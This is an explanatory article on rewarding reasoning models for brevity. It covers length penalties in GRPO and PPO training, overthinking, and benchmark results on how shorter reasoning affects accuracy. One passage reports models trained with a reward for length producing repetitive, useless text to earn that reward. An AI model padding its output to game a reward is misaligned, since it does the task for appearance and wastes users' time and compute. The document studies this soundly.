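# Rewarding brevity in reasoning systems and what it costs in accuracy

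## What does it mean to reward a reasoning system for brevity, and why is it done?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers build such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewarding brevity means scoring attempts on length as well as correctness, so that the shorter of two correct attempts scores higher. Developers do this mostly to save money and time, since the working can be many times as long as the answer. But shortening the working risks making the model less accurate on hard problems, because it relies on the working to solve them.

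### A trace and what it costs

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works on a problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, prints part of a trace in which the model tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice to reach x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over from the original equation. DeepSeek had rewarded only correct final answers in the required format, and had not taught the model to double back. During training, the traces grew steadily longer while accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

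Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) describes how the model draws each new token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and every token so far. A trace of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 consecutive steps, and the user waits through all of them. Later tokens also take more computation than early ones, because the transformer, the standard design, relates each new token to all the earlier ones. This part of the computation therefore grows with the square of the length, and the memory it uses grows in proportion to the length.

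*Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, gave the price of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 as $60 per million generated tokens. At that rate, a 12,000-token trace costs 72 cents and a 40-token answer costs about a quarter of a cent. The price dates from early 2025, but the trace would cost 300 times as much as the answer at any flat price per token.

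### Overthinking

Not all the tokens a reasoning model generates help it answer. Researchers use "overthinking" to mean long reasoning on questions that do not need it. In the standard example, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models the question in the title of their paper, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, had the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the sum 13 times in all and bringing in binary, Roman numerals and modular arithmetic. When Sui and colleagues asked in March 2025 whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, QwQ-32B took 19 seconds to answer and DeepSeek-R1 took 42 seconds.

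These examples are anecdotal, but Chen and colleagues also measured the repetition. They ran QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from elementary school to high-school competitions, and split each trace into successive solutions. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time and generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. Much of the remaining text was therefore redundant, but in up to 8% of these responses the correct answer appeared only in a later solution. A developer who wants to cut the repetition has to find a way to keep those later correct answers.

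Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on easy and hard tasks in *OptimalThinkingBench*. The easy set contains questions such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre steel rod, and every reasoning model used at least 100 tokens per question on it. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, can run with reasoning on or off, so the two modes can be compared directly. On the easy set, reasoning raised its accuracy from 95.9% to 98.1% and used 1,588 tokens per question. On a set of hard puzzles and competition problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 14.0% to 47.7%, and the average output grew from 2,223 tokens to 13,858. Some of the accuracy gain on the hard set is due to task selection, because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only tasks on which a small reasoning model had beaten a much larger non-reasoning one by more than ten points. Even so, the case for shortening reasoning is strong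 on trivial questions and weakens as questions get harder.

An ideal model would adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task by itself, and DeepSeek-R1 partly does. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the model, reports that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones but still overthinks the simple ones.

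### How a score becomes behaviour

The training method relies on problems with answers that a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one; for code, it runs the submission against test cases. Most of the work on length uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close relative. One round of it goes like this:

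1. The model makes several complete attempts at the same problem. Each attempt is a rollout, and together they form a group.
2. The program gives each rollout a reward.
3. It then computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better its reward is than the group's average. In GRPO the advantage is (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. The update makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

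DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. For a smaller example, suppose a question has four rollouts. A is correct and takes 2,000 tokens, B is correct and takes 6,000, C is wrong after 1,000, and D is wrong after 8,000. If only correctness counts, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives A and B an advantage of +1 each and C and D −1 each. Arora and Zanette used a variant that subtracts the average of the other three rollouts' rewards and skips the division, which gives +0.67 and −0.67 instead.

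With either version, A and B receive the same score, although B used three times as many tokens. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) say reasoning models are verbose because of this equal scoring. A correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000, so the model has no incentive to keep its reasoning short.

### Two basic formulas

A length penalty is any part of the training reward that falls as the output grows longer. The plainest kind is the all-answer penalty, which charges right and wrong answers alike:

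R = c − λL

Here R is the reward, c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, L is the length in tokens, and λ is the penalty coefficient, which sets how strongly length counts against correctness. Su and Cardie (2025) used this formula as their baseline in *Thinking Fast and Right*.

The correct-only penalty charges only the answers that are right:

R = c(1 − α·f(L))

The function f rises from 0 to 1 with length, and α is again a penalty coefficient, here between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Because α is below 1, even the longest correct answer earns more than any wrong one. In Arora and Zanette's version, f depends on how a rollout's length compares with the other correct rollouts for the same problem, so a correct answer of average length gets f = 0.5 whether the average is 300 tokens or 10,000. They chose this to avoid penalizing answers more heavily just because a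 problem needs long working.

If, for example, λ is 0.05 per thousand tokens, α is 0.5, and f(L) is L ÷ 10,000, correct rollouts earn the same reward under both formulas, which differ only in how they reward wrong ones.

| Rollout | Correctness only: reward, advantage | All-answer penalty: reward, advantage | Correct-only penalty: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, 2,000 tokens | 1, +1.00 | 0.90, +1.15 | 0.90, +1.23 |
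| B: correct, 6,000 tokens | 1, +1.00 | 0.70, +0.78 | 0.70, +0.74 |
| C: wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0, −1.00 | −0.05, −0.63 | 0, −0.98 |
| D: wrong, 8,000 tokens | 0, −1.00 | −0.40, −1.29 | 0, −0.98 |

Both penalties now favour A over B, as the developer wanted. The all-answer penalty also pushes down the long failure D about twice as hard as the short failure C, so the model learns to keep its failed attempts short. That would be harmless if the model could predict which attempts would fail. On a hard problem it often can't, and a long attempt that fails may look much like a successful one for most of its length.

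### Other ways to press for simplicity

Penalizing length in the training reward is one of several ways to shorten a system's reasoning, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

A developer can instead set a hard cut-off. Training stops each rollout at a fixed number of tokens, and a rollout that hasn't reached an answer by then gets no credit for correctness. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls truncation the simplest length penalty. It doesn't penalize length below the limit, so with a cap of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer after 500 earns the same reward as one after 3,900. Training runs need some cap anyway for practical reasons, and even a generous one can constrain the model. When DeepSeek raised its limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 after 8,200 steps, both the accuracy and the length of the outputs jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been cutting off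 useful work.

The pressure to be brief can also come after training, through an instruction in the prompt or an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The main practical difference from training is that the user can turn the amount of reasoning back up. The two approaches overlap, since a model may need training before it can follow such an instruction. Sui and colleagues describe a method called L1 that adds "Think for N tokens" to the training problems and penalises the model for missing the target.

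A reward for reasoning that is easy to check aims to reduce the reader's effort rather than the token count. Such rewards are rarer than rewards for brevity. The nearest example in DeepSeek's work is a reward for keeping to one language, which it added because an earlier model had mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. The reward was the share of the trace's words in the target language. It made the traces more readable but, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges, made the model slightly worse at its tasks. Ease of checking can conflict with brevity. A proof with every step written out is much easier to verify than one that skips half of them, but it is longer.

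Researchers penalised networks for computation before reasoning models existed. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a network choose how many steps to spend on each input and added a "ponder cost" for every step. He had to pick the coefficient for this cost by hand, and the network's behaviour was "quite sensitive" to it. *PonderNet* (2021) repeated this criticism of the coefficient, and Su and Cardie criticise λ for the same reason, since too large a value leads to short wrong answers and too small a value barely shortens anything.

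### The tests, and how to read scores on them

Four tests turn up again and again in this research.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. Its test set has 1,319 of them, and a middle-school student should be able to solve every one.
- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder competition for strong high-school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless.
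- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Researchers usually report its "Diamond" subset. With four options per question, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.4% on GSM8K in tests by Chen and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues reported that it scored 97.3% on MATH-500, 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. By early 2025, a leading model therefore had little room to improve on GSM8K and MATH-500. Leading models have improved so much since then that the same is now true of AIME and GPQA Diamond.

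Most published experiments on length penalties, however, use small models. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, measured a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network; large models have hundreds of billions) before any training for brevity. It scored 81.2% on GSM8K with an average of 1,683 tokens, 85.0% on MATH-500 with 4,662, and 21.9% on AIME 2025 with 12,158. Researchers usually measure a problem's difficulty by the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at it that are correct, so difficulty depends on the model. By that measure, AIME is very hard for the small model and fairly easy for the best current ones.

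If a model's GSM8K score doesn't change after it has learned to be brief, that is only weak evidence that it can still solve hard problems, because most GSM8K problems never needed long reasoning. AIME is more informative for small models but noisy, because one year's two exams contain only 30 problems in total, so a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points.

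## Are shorter answers less accurate before any penalty is applied?

In models not trained for brevity, correct answers are usually shorter than wrong ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) sampled several attempts per problem from four open models and averaged the lengths of correct and wrong attempts separately. The first two models in the table are small reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The other two are not reasoning models.

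| Model | MATH-500: tokens when correct, when wrong | AIME 2024: tokens when correct, when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518, 11,519 | 7,462, 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204, 10,436 | 6,953, 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477, 815 | 779, 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529, 1,107 | 932, 1,333 |

The pattern also appears outside mathematics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's errors on a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, clustered among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. If long answers are mostly the wrong ones, as such results seem to suggest, a length penalty should reduce both computation and mistakes.

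### Hard problems make answers both longer and worse

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the averages pool easy problems with hard ones, and models write more and fail more on hard problems. In *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street-level photographs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces on the examples that took human annotators longer. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives clearer evidence from a test of decisions in long tasks, where the right choice depends on later work. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned longest at the test level where they were least accurate. Yet moving from the lowest effort setting to the highest lowered Sol's accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised Luna's by 2.2, so the extra reasoning did little, if anything, to cause their failures.

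Length and accuracy can even be negatively correlated overall when longer reasoning helps on every problem. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at an easy problem and 200 at a hard one, half of them shorter and half longer:

| Attempts | Tokens each | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, shorter | 1,000 | 90 |
| Easy problem, longer | 2,000 | 95 |
| Hard problem, shorter | 8,000 | 10 |
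| Hard problem, longer | 12,000 | 30 |

The 225 correct attempts average 3,200 tokens and the 175 wrong ones about 9,000, and the correlation between length and correctness is −0.64. Despite this correlation, accuracy would fall from 56% to 50% if every attempt were of the shorter kind, and the average length would fall from 5,750 tokens to 4,500.

Failure can also directly make an answer longer. A model that hasn't found an answer tends to keep going, and some attempts reach what Fatemi and colleagues call dead ends, where the model repeats itself endlessly or wanders off the problem. This still happens in recent models. On *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic puzzles from Fudan University and Tencent, GLM-5.3 reached its 131,000-token limit without a usable answer in 99 of 585 runs.

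The same team grouped the puzzles into thirds by difficulty and compared correct and wrong answers from seven leading models within each third. GLM-5.3 and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro wrote more when wrong in every third. Claude Opus 5 did the opposite. In the hardest third, its median trace was 73,400 tokens when correct and 9,500 when wrong, which suggests that it often stopped too soon. The other four models wrote more when wrong on the easiest third and more when correct on the other two. Each third still mixes puzzles of different difficulty, so the comparison only partly corrects for difficulty, but it shows that correct answers are not generally shorter across current models.

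### Does failure during training lengthen answers?

Fatemi and colleagues have a different explanation for long wrong answers. They argue that reinforcement learning itself lengthens outputs when most attempts fail, whether or not the extra text helps. Their main argument concerns proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward as the text grows, and it adjusts the model so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. For an answer of T tokens, they derive

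average loss ∝ −R ÷ (T(1 − λ))

plus an error term. R is the final reward minus the value network's last prediction. The setting λ, usually 0.95, controls how quickly credit or blame for the outcome fades as PPO works back from the end of the answer. At 0.95 it fades by 5% per token, so the total comes to about 20 times R however long the answer is, and PPO then divides that total by the length. With R at −0.5, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.01 and one of 10,000 tokens has a loss of 0.001. Long failures therefore get off more lightly. With a positive R the signs reverse, and short successes do best.

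The derivation assumes that λ is below 1, that the only reward comes at the end, that the value network's prediction barely changes between tokens, and that R has the same sign as the reward. The last assumption may not hold, because after enough failures on a hopeless problem, the value network should predict failure, which would leave R near zero and remove most of the pressure toward longer answers. Fatemi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The loss fell as its answers grew longer, which fits the formula, but the test covered only one small model and four problems.

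GRPO similarly favours longer outputs when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because the negative advantage of a wrong answer also penalizes the token that ends it. But if the whole group is wrong, every advantage is zero and this pressure disappears. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four unsolvable problems, the outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suspect the cause is a separate term in the loss that penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour, since this penalty is smaller for short outputs. Training on unsolvable problems can therefore lengthen or shorten outputs, depending on the algorithm.

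They therefore propose training in two phases, first on hard problems to build ability, then on problems the model solves at least occasionally, where successes push the model towards short answers. Neither phase includes a length penalty. They treated the R1 models as having completed the first phase and ran the second with PPO on eight problems from the MATH training set. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for a response without an answer in the required box.

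| Test | 1.5B model: accuracy before, after | 1.5B model: tokens before, after | 7B model: accuracy before, after | 7B model: tokens before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2%, 81.0% | 4,842, 1,965 | 92.9%, 90.3% | 3,718, 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5%, 30.0% | 12,104, 6,752 | 53.3%, 51.7% | 10,510, 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6%, 69.4% | 7,847, 2,936 | 89.4%, 88.1% | 5,674, 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6%, 53.1% | 2,597, 821 | 50.7%, 58.1% | 1,093, 701 |

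AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME, and MMLU-STEM consists of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. All six mathematics scores fell, by between 1.2 and 3.2 points. Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, and the average over the four tests rose slightly for both models, but only because MMLU-STEM scores improved. The smaller model's drop on AIME is three attempts out of 120, which could easily be chance. Its drop on MATH-500 is 64 out of 2,000, which is harder to attribute to chance.

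The reduction in length is still large for such a small loss in accuracy. The second phase of training also raised the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score from 70% to 81% when the model always picked its most likely next token instead of sampling. Much of the original length was evidently unnecessary, though the results do not show that all of it was.

### Several attempts at the same question

Comparing answers to the same question controls for differences in difficulty. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per question from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. They ranked each question's answers from shortest to longest, then computed accuracy at each rank across all the questions in GSM8K and, separately, in MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes.

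When answers to the same question were ranked from shortest to longest, accuracy generally rose over the first few ranks and then fell. R1-Distill was most accurate with its second-shortest answers on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest answers on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. In all four cases, the shortest answer was correct for more than 60% of questions.

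The drop in accuracy among the longest answers is harder to interpret. Wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, close enough to the token limit that many of the longest attempts may have been cut off. A long attempt may also be one in which the model made an early mistake and never recovered. The shortest answers weren't cut off by the limit, so their lower accuracy is better evidence that a model can stop too soon.

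Su and colleagues also found that the models did not reliably write more as questions got harder. DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens on MATH questions that neither model ever solved. It averaged 6,646 on questions that it solved at least once but R1-Distill never did, which were presumably easier for it. They call this underthinking. On questions beyond its ability, a model may fail to notice the difficulty or may lack the knowledge to keep going.

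*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar peak in newer models of up to 8 billion parameters, but only on questions that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The paper measured each answer's length relative to the average length of correct answers to the same question. This places correct answers near the middle of the scale and probably creates part of the peak.

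### Forcing a model to keep thinking

Experimenters can test cause and effect more directly by changing the length of the reasoning themselves. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this with three R1 distillations of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When a model was about to end its reasoning, they suppressed the end marker, added the word "Wait", and let the model continue, repeating this several times. With the smallest model on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The initial rise shows that, even on grade-school problems, the model had been stopping when more reasoning would still have improved its accuracy.

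One of their examples shows the later decline. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The model correctly calculated a profit of $70,000 and still had that answer after 5,000 tokens of forced thinking. By 12,000 tokens, it had changed its answer to a loss of $10,000.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of a model's answers. In their simplified model, answers lie on a line in a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve centred on the right answer. If D is the distance between the two centres and S is the sum of the two variances, then

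expected reward = exp(−D² ÷ 2S) ÷ √(2πS)

This is highest when S equals D². If the answers centre on the wrong place, some extra spread helps because more of them land near the right one. Once S exceeds D², more spread means fewer land there, and if the centre is already right, any spread hurts. To test this, they sampled many final answers after each "Wait" and used entropy to measure how varied the answers were. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. They conclude that the early gains in accuracy are largely an illusion produced by randomness.

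The entropy measurements support the second half of this account better than the first. More scattered answers would explain falling accuracy, but a rise in both entropy and accuracy doesn't show that the scatter caused the improvement. The simplified model also gives credit for near misses, which mathematics tests do not, and it assumes a fixed centre, which excludes better reasoning as an explanation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared models trained at different penalty strengths and found that the most common answer kept improving with length even as individual answers scattered around it.

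Ghosal and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two 32-billion-parameter models, cutting reasoning short as well as extending it. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the R1 distillation's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The loss is much smaller than the gain, and it is doubtful. The paper describes one deterministic answer per problem. If that is right, accuracy can only change in steps of about 1.7 points, so it can't have dropped by 0.9. The paper's count of answers that changed between right and wrong also implies a net loss of 18 correct answers between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but the reported accuracy rose slightly over that range.

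To check whether forcing distorts the result, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 traces that had passed 8,000 tokens naturally and found that accuracy also fell with length among them. But naturally long traces come disproportionately from hard problems, so the check brings back the confounding that the experiment was meant to remove.

Forcing a model past its own stopping point also differs from giving it room to finish. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B on AIME and changed only the token limit, without adding "Wait". The model scored 34.2% with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 78.8% with 64,000. At the lower limit, two thirds of its attempts were cut off before they finished, so the tokens past 16,000 were often part of the solution.

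### What an untrained model cannot show

All these experiments study the model without training it to be brief. The shorter attempts that researchers pick out were short for a reason, perhaps because the model found a good approach early. Training with a length penalty rewards short attempts whatever the reason, and this changes the model. It may learn to write the same reasoning more compactly, or to leave out steps it needed.

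Su and colleagues sampled two answers per question and trained their models to prefer the shorter one, without checking whether it was right. Average length fell by roughly 30% to 60%, and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fluctuated but did not decline markedly. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, though correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a length penalty on all answers, its outputs became shorter at first but later grew again, mainly because its wrong answers were getting longer. They suspect that continued training had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

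Zavidnyi and colleagues compared stopping a model early with training it to answer within a token limit. Stopping the original Qwen3.5-4B at 4,000 tokens and making it answer at once raised its AIME accuracy by 8.9 points over letting it run out of tokens. Training the model under a 4,000-token cap raised accuracy at that limit by 34.8 points, so the original model's accuracy when cut off was far below what it could learn to achieve within the same limit. With 64,000 tokens available, however, the trained model scored 30.2 points below the original. It seldom used the extra tokens, and adding "Wait" to make it continue did not improve its AIME score.

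## How much accuracy does training for brevity cost on hard problems?

In controlled experiments on hard competition mathematics, the effect of training for brevity has ranged from no measurable loss of accuracy to a drop of about 17 percentage points. The size of the drop depends on how heavily the reward favors brevity and on which problems the model shortens its work on. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

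Reinforcement learning changes a model's accuracy and output length even when the reward ignores length. Comparing a model trained with a length penalty to the original model therefore mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of the extra training. A better control is a copy of the original trained the same way, but with the penalty coefficient set to zero.

### One penalty at five strengths

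Arora and Zanette made this comparison by training the 1.5B and 7B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen for 100 steps each on 3,200 mathematics problems. They used their correct-only length penalty with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. At α = 0.4, a correct rollout earns a reward of 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer than the average correct rollout for its problem, and 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter.

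The 7B model lost the most accuracy on GSM8K, the easiest of the three tests. As α rose from 0 to 0.4, its score fell from 93.6% to 82.3% on GSM8K, from 92.7% to 83.3% on MATH-500, and from 53.7% to 51.3% on AIME 2024. The 1.5B model lost 16.9, 12.3 and 3.4 points on the same three tests.

The small loss on AIME doesn't show that the model can solve hard problems with short reasoning, because its reasoning on them stayed long. The 7B model cut its GSM8K answers by 92%, from 1,346 tokens to 106, but its AIME answers by only 16%, from 11,725 to 9,832. The penalty ranks only correct rollouts. On an easy problem all eight may be correct, but on a hard one there may be one or none, which leaves nothing to rank. So most of the pressure to be brief probably fell on problems that the model already solved.

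The AIME loss is also too small to trust. Each AIME score comes from ten attempts at each of 30 problems, so a 2.4-point loss is seven attempts out of 300. The scores don't fall steadily as α rises, but go from 53.7% to 56.0%, 51.3%, 53.3% and 51.3%. The GSM8K loss is about 149 problems out of 1,319, far more than chance would explain.

In theory, this penalty need not reduce accuracy. Arora and Zanette prove that the policy with the highest expected reward is always correct, because every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. The proof assumes that the model can set its answers to each problem independently and has a correct answer available for every problem. Real models use the same parameters for all problems, so a habit learned on easy problems can carry over to hard ones. Training for 100 steps may also leave the model far from the optimum. Arora and Zanette suspect that at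 α = 0.4 the length fell too fast for the model to adapt.

A cruder method reduced AIME accuracy far more. It trained the original 7B model to imitate the shortest correct solution among eight samples per problem. AIME accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20.0% as the average solution length dropped by 57%, while MATH-500 fell from 93.3% to 78.2% and GSM8K from 92.6% to 87.9%. The training data excluded roughly 700 of the 3,200 problems because the model had not solved them.

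### Accuracy can peak at an intermediate length

Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three models: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B, and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no training as a reasoning model. They tried three ways of favouring short answers on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, including Arora and Zanette's penalty. They used only the adaptive length penalty (ALP) from *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) on the two Qwen3 models. ALP penalises each token more heavily on problems that the model usually solves. For each method, they varied the strength and kept the rest of the training the same, then compared the resulting models by average length.

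On R1-Distill, accuracy rose with output length, then levelled off or fell. On all four mathematics tests, the most accurate version wrote outputs of intermediate length. Accuracy on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP+, also peaked and then declined. The effect was largest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without one scored 19.5% using over 12,000.

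That result did not hold for every model and test. Qwen3-1.7B did as well or slightly better with no penalty. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, both Qwen3 models kept improving with length across the whole range. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4% to 35.6% and Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3% to 21.5%, so the versions trained hardest for brevity each scored about eight points lower. Nohara and colleagues think it plausible that accuracy on this test peaks beyond the lengths they tried. If so, a developer who tunes the penalty on an easier test will set it too high for harder problems.

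They checked two other explanations on R1-Distill. Models that write less also process fewer tokens in training, so the short versions might have done worse because they learned less. But they still did worse when every version got the same 576 GPU-hours, which gave the short ones more training steps. The long versions might have run out of room at the 32,000-token test limit. But doubling the limit left the curve unchanged, and most attempts that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000. This rules out the idea that the long attempts needed only a little more space, though some of the decline may still come from attempts that never end.

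### One attempt or a majority vote

The peak describes single attempts, and a user who samples several answers may see something different. Nohara and colleagues sampled each problem 16 or 64 times and grouped the attempts by final answer. For code, they grouped programs by what the programs output on a set of test inputs. The answer with the largest group is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the mode is correct, and mode leakage measures how far the attempts scatter:

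mode leakage = average over problems of (1 − share of attempts that give the mode)

In most settings, the most common answer (the mode) was correct more often as reasoning length increased, even where single-attempt accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Leakage, the scattering of answers away from the mode, rose steadily with length on Qwen3-4B-Base. On the other two models, it was generally higher at short and long lengths than in between. Short-reasoning versions gave scattered answers because they hadn't settled on one, while the answers from long-reasoning versions varied around a mode that was right more often.

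Suppose a model that reasons briefly is tested on 100 problems. Its most common answer is correct on 60 of them, and it gives that answer in 90% of its attempts at those problems. A second model reasons at length, and its most common answer is correct on 80 problems, but it gives that answer in only 65% of its attempts at them. If all other attempts are wrong, the brief model is correct in 54% of single attempts and the second model in 52%. A user who takes one answer per question is better off with the brief model, which is slightly more accurate and much cheaper to run. With a majority vote over many attempts, the brief model scores 60% and the second model 80%.

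Sampling the brief model more often won't close this gap. Extra votes only make its most common answer more certain to win, and that answer is wrong on 40 of the 100 problems. A length penalty that seems harmless, or even helpful, when users sample once can therefore lower the best accuracy that voting can reach. But voting sixteen times with attempts of 12,000 tokens uses 192,000 tokens for one question, and as Arora and Zanette note, voting works only where answers can be matched with one another, as in mathematics.

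### Which problems are sensitive to length?

The accuracy peak that He and colleagues found in untrained models appeared only on partly solvable problems. Accuracy was high at nearly every length on problems with a pass rate above 75%, though it dropped slightly for unusually long attempts. It was low at every length on problems with a pass rate of 25% or less.

They then trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with two deliberately simple rewards:

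short reward = c − L ÷ 6,144

long reward = c + L ÷ 6,144

Here c and L again stand for correctness and length, and 6,144 tokens is the longest output allowed in training. The short reward is a severe all-answer penalty because an answer at the limit loses a full point, the same amount a correct answer earns. It shortened outputs at every level of difficulty. Accuracy barely changed on the easiest and hardest problems but improved on many of the partly solvable ones, especially those with a pass rate between 25% and 50%.

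He and colleagues conclude that long answers had been overriding correct reasoning on these borderline problems. However, they compare the trained models with untrained ones, and the reward for short answers also favors correctness, so some of the improvement may come from that part of the reward. When they trained Qwen3-4B for correctness alone, its average over four harder tests rose from 52.7% to 54.8%.

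The flat result on the hardest problems could also hide a loss of ability. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, its accuracy on that problem can fall by at most 10 points, so even a complete loss looks small. He and colleagues stopped every attempt at 16,384 tokens when they measured difficulty, so a problem that takes 25,000 tokens to solve would count the same as one the model can't solve at any length.

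Late in training, the three models reacted differently to the reward for short outputs. Qwen3-1.7B's outputs shrank gradually until about step 35, after which both their length and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3-4B's correct answers kept getting shorter, but its wrong ones grew long again, and far fewer of its attempts reached a readable final answer. Accuracy among the attempts that did reach one stayed about the same, so a developer who scored only those attempts would miss the failure. Qwen3-8B's outputs stayed short and accurate, though they lengthened slightly near the end.

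Under the long reward, all three models quickly began to write much longer outputs, but their reasoning did not improve. The share of attempts that reached an answer fell to around 35% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest, while accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. Much of the added text was repetition. For example, when asked for the ratio of a room's length to its perimeter, Qwen3-1.7B worked out the perimeter as 60 feet and then immediately worked it out again. So extra length that a model produces to earn a reward may be useless, even on problems where naturally longer work helps.

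### A penalty on checking a correct answer

Not every token after the right answer is waste, but many are, and researchers at Amazon and Universitat Pompeu Fabra built a reward around them. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, trained models in two stages. In one version of the first stage, the model learned from its own traces with the closing summary removed. The second stage was reinforcement learning with this reward for a correct response:

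R = correctness reward − (tokens after the first correct answer ÷ total tokens)

If a correct answer is worth 1 and the model first reaches it 3,000 tokens into a 10,000-token response, the response gets a reward of 0.3. The reward does not penalize the length of wrong responses or the tokens a model uses to correct an initial wrong answer.

According to the paper's summary, Qwen3-8B's responses were 28% shorter and its accuracy fell 1.6 points, while Qwen3-32B's responses were 40% shorter and its accuracy fell 2.5 points, averaged over seven tests. The paper's detailed results put the losses at 1.2 and 2.6 points. The paper reports individual tests only for the 8B model, so we can infer little about hard problems from the 32B average.

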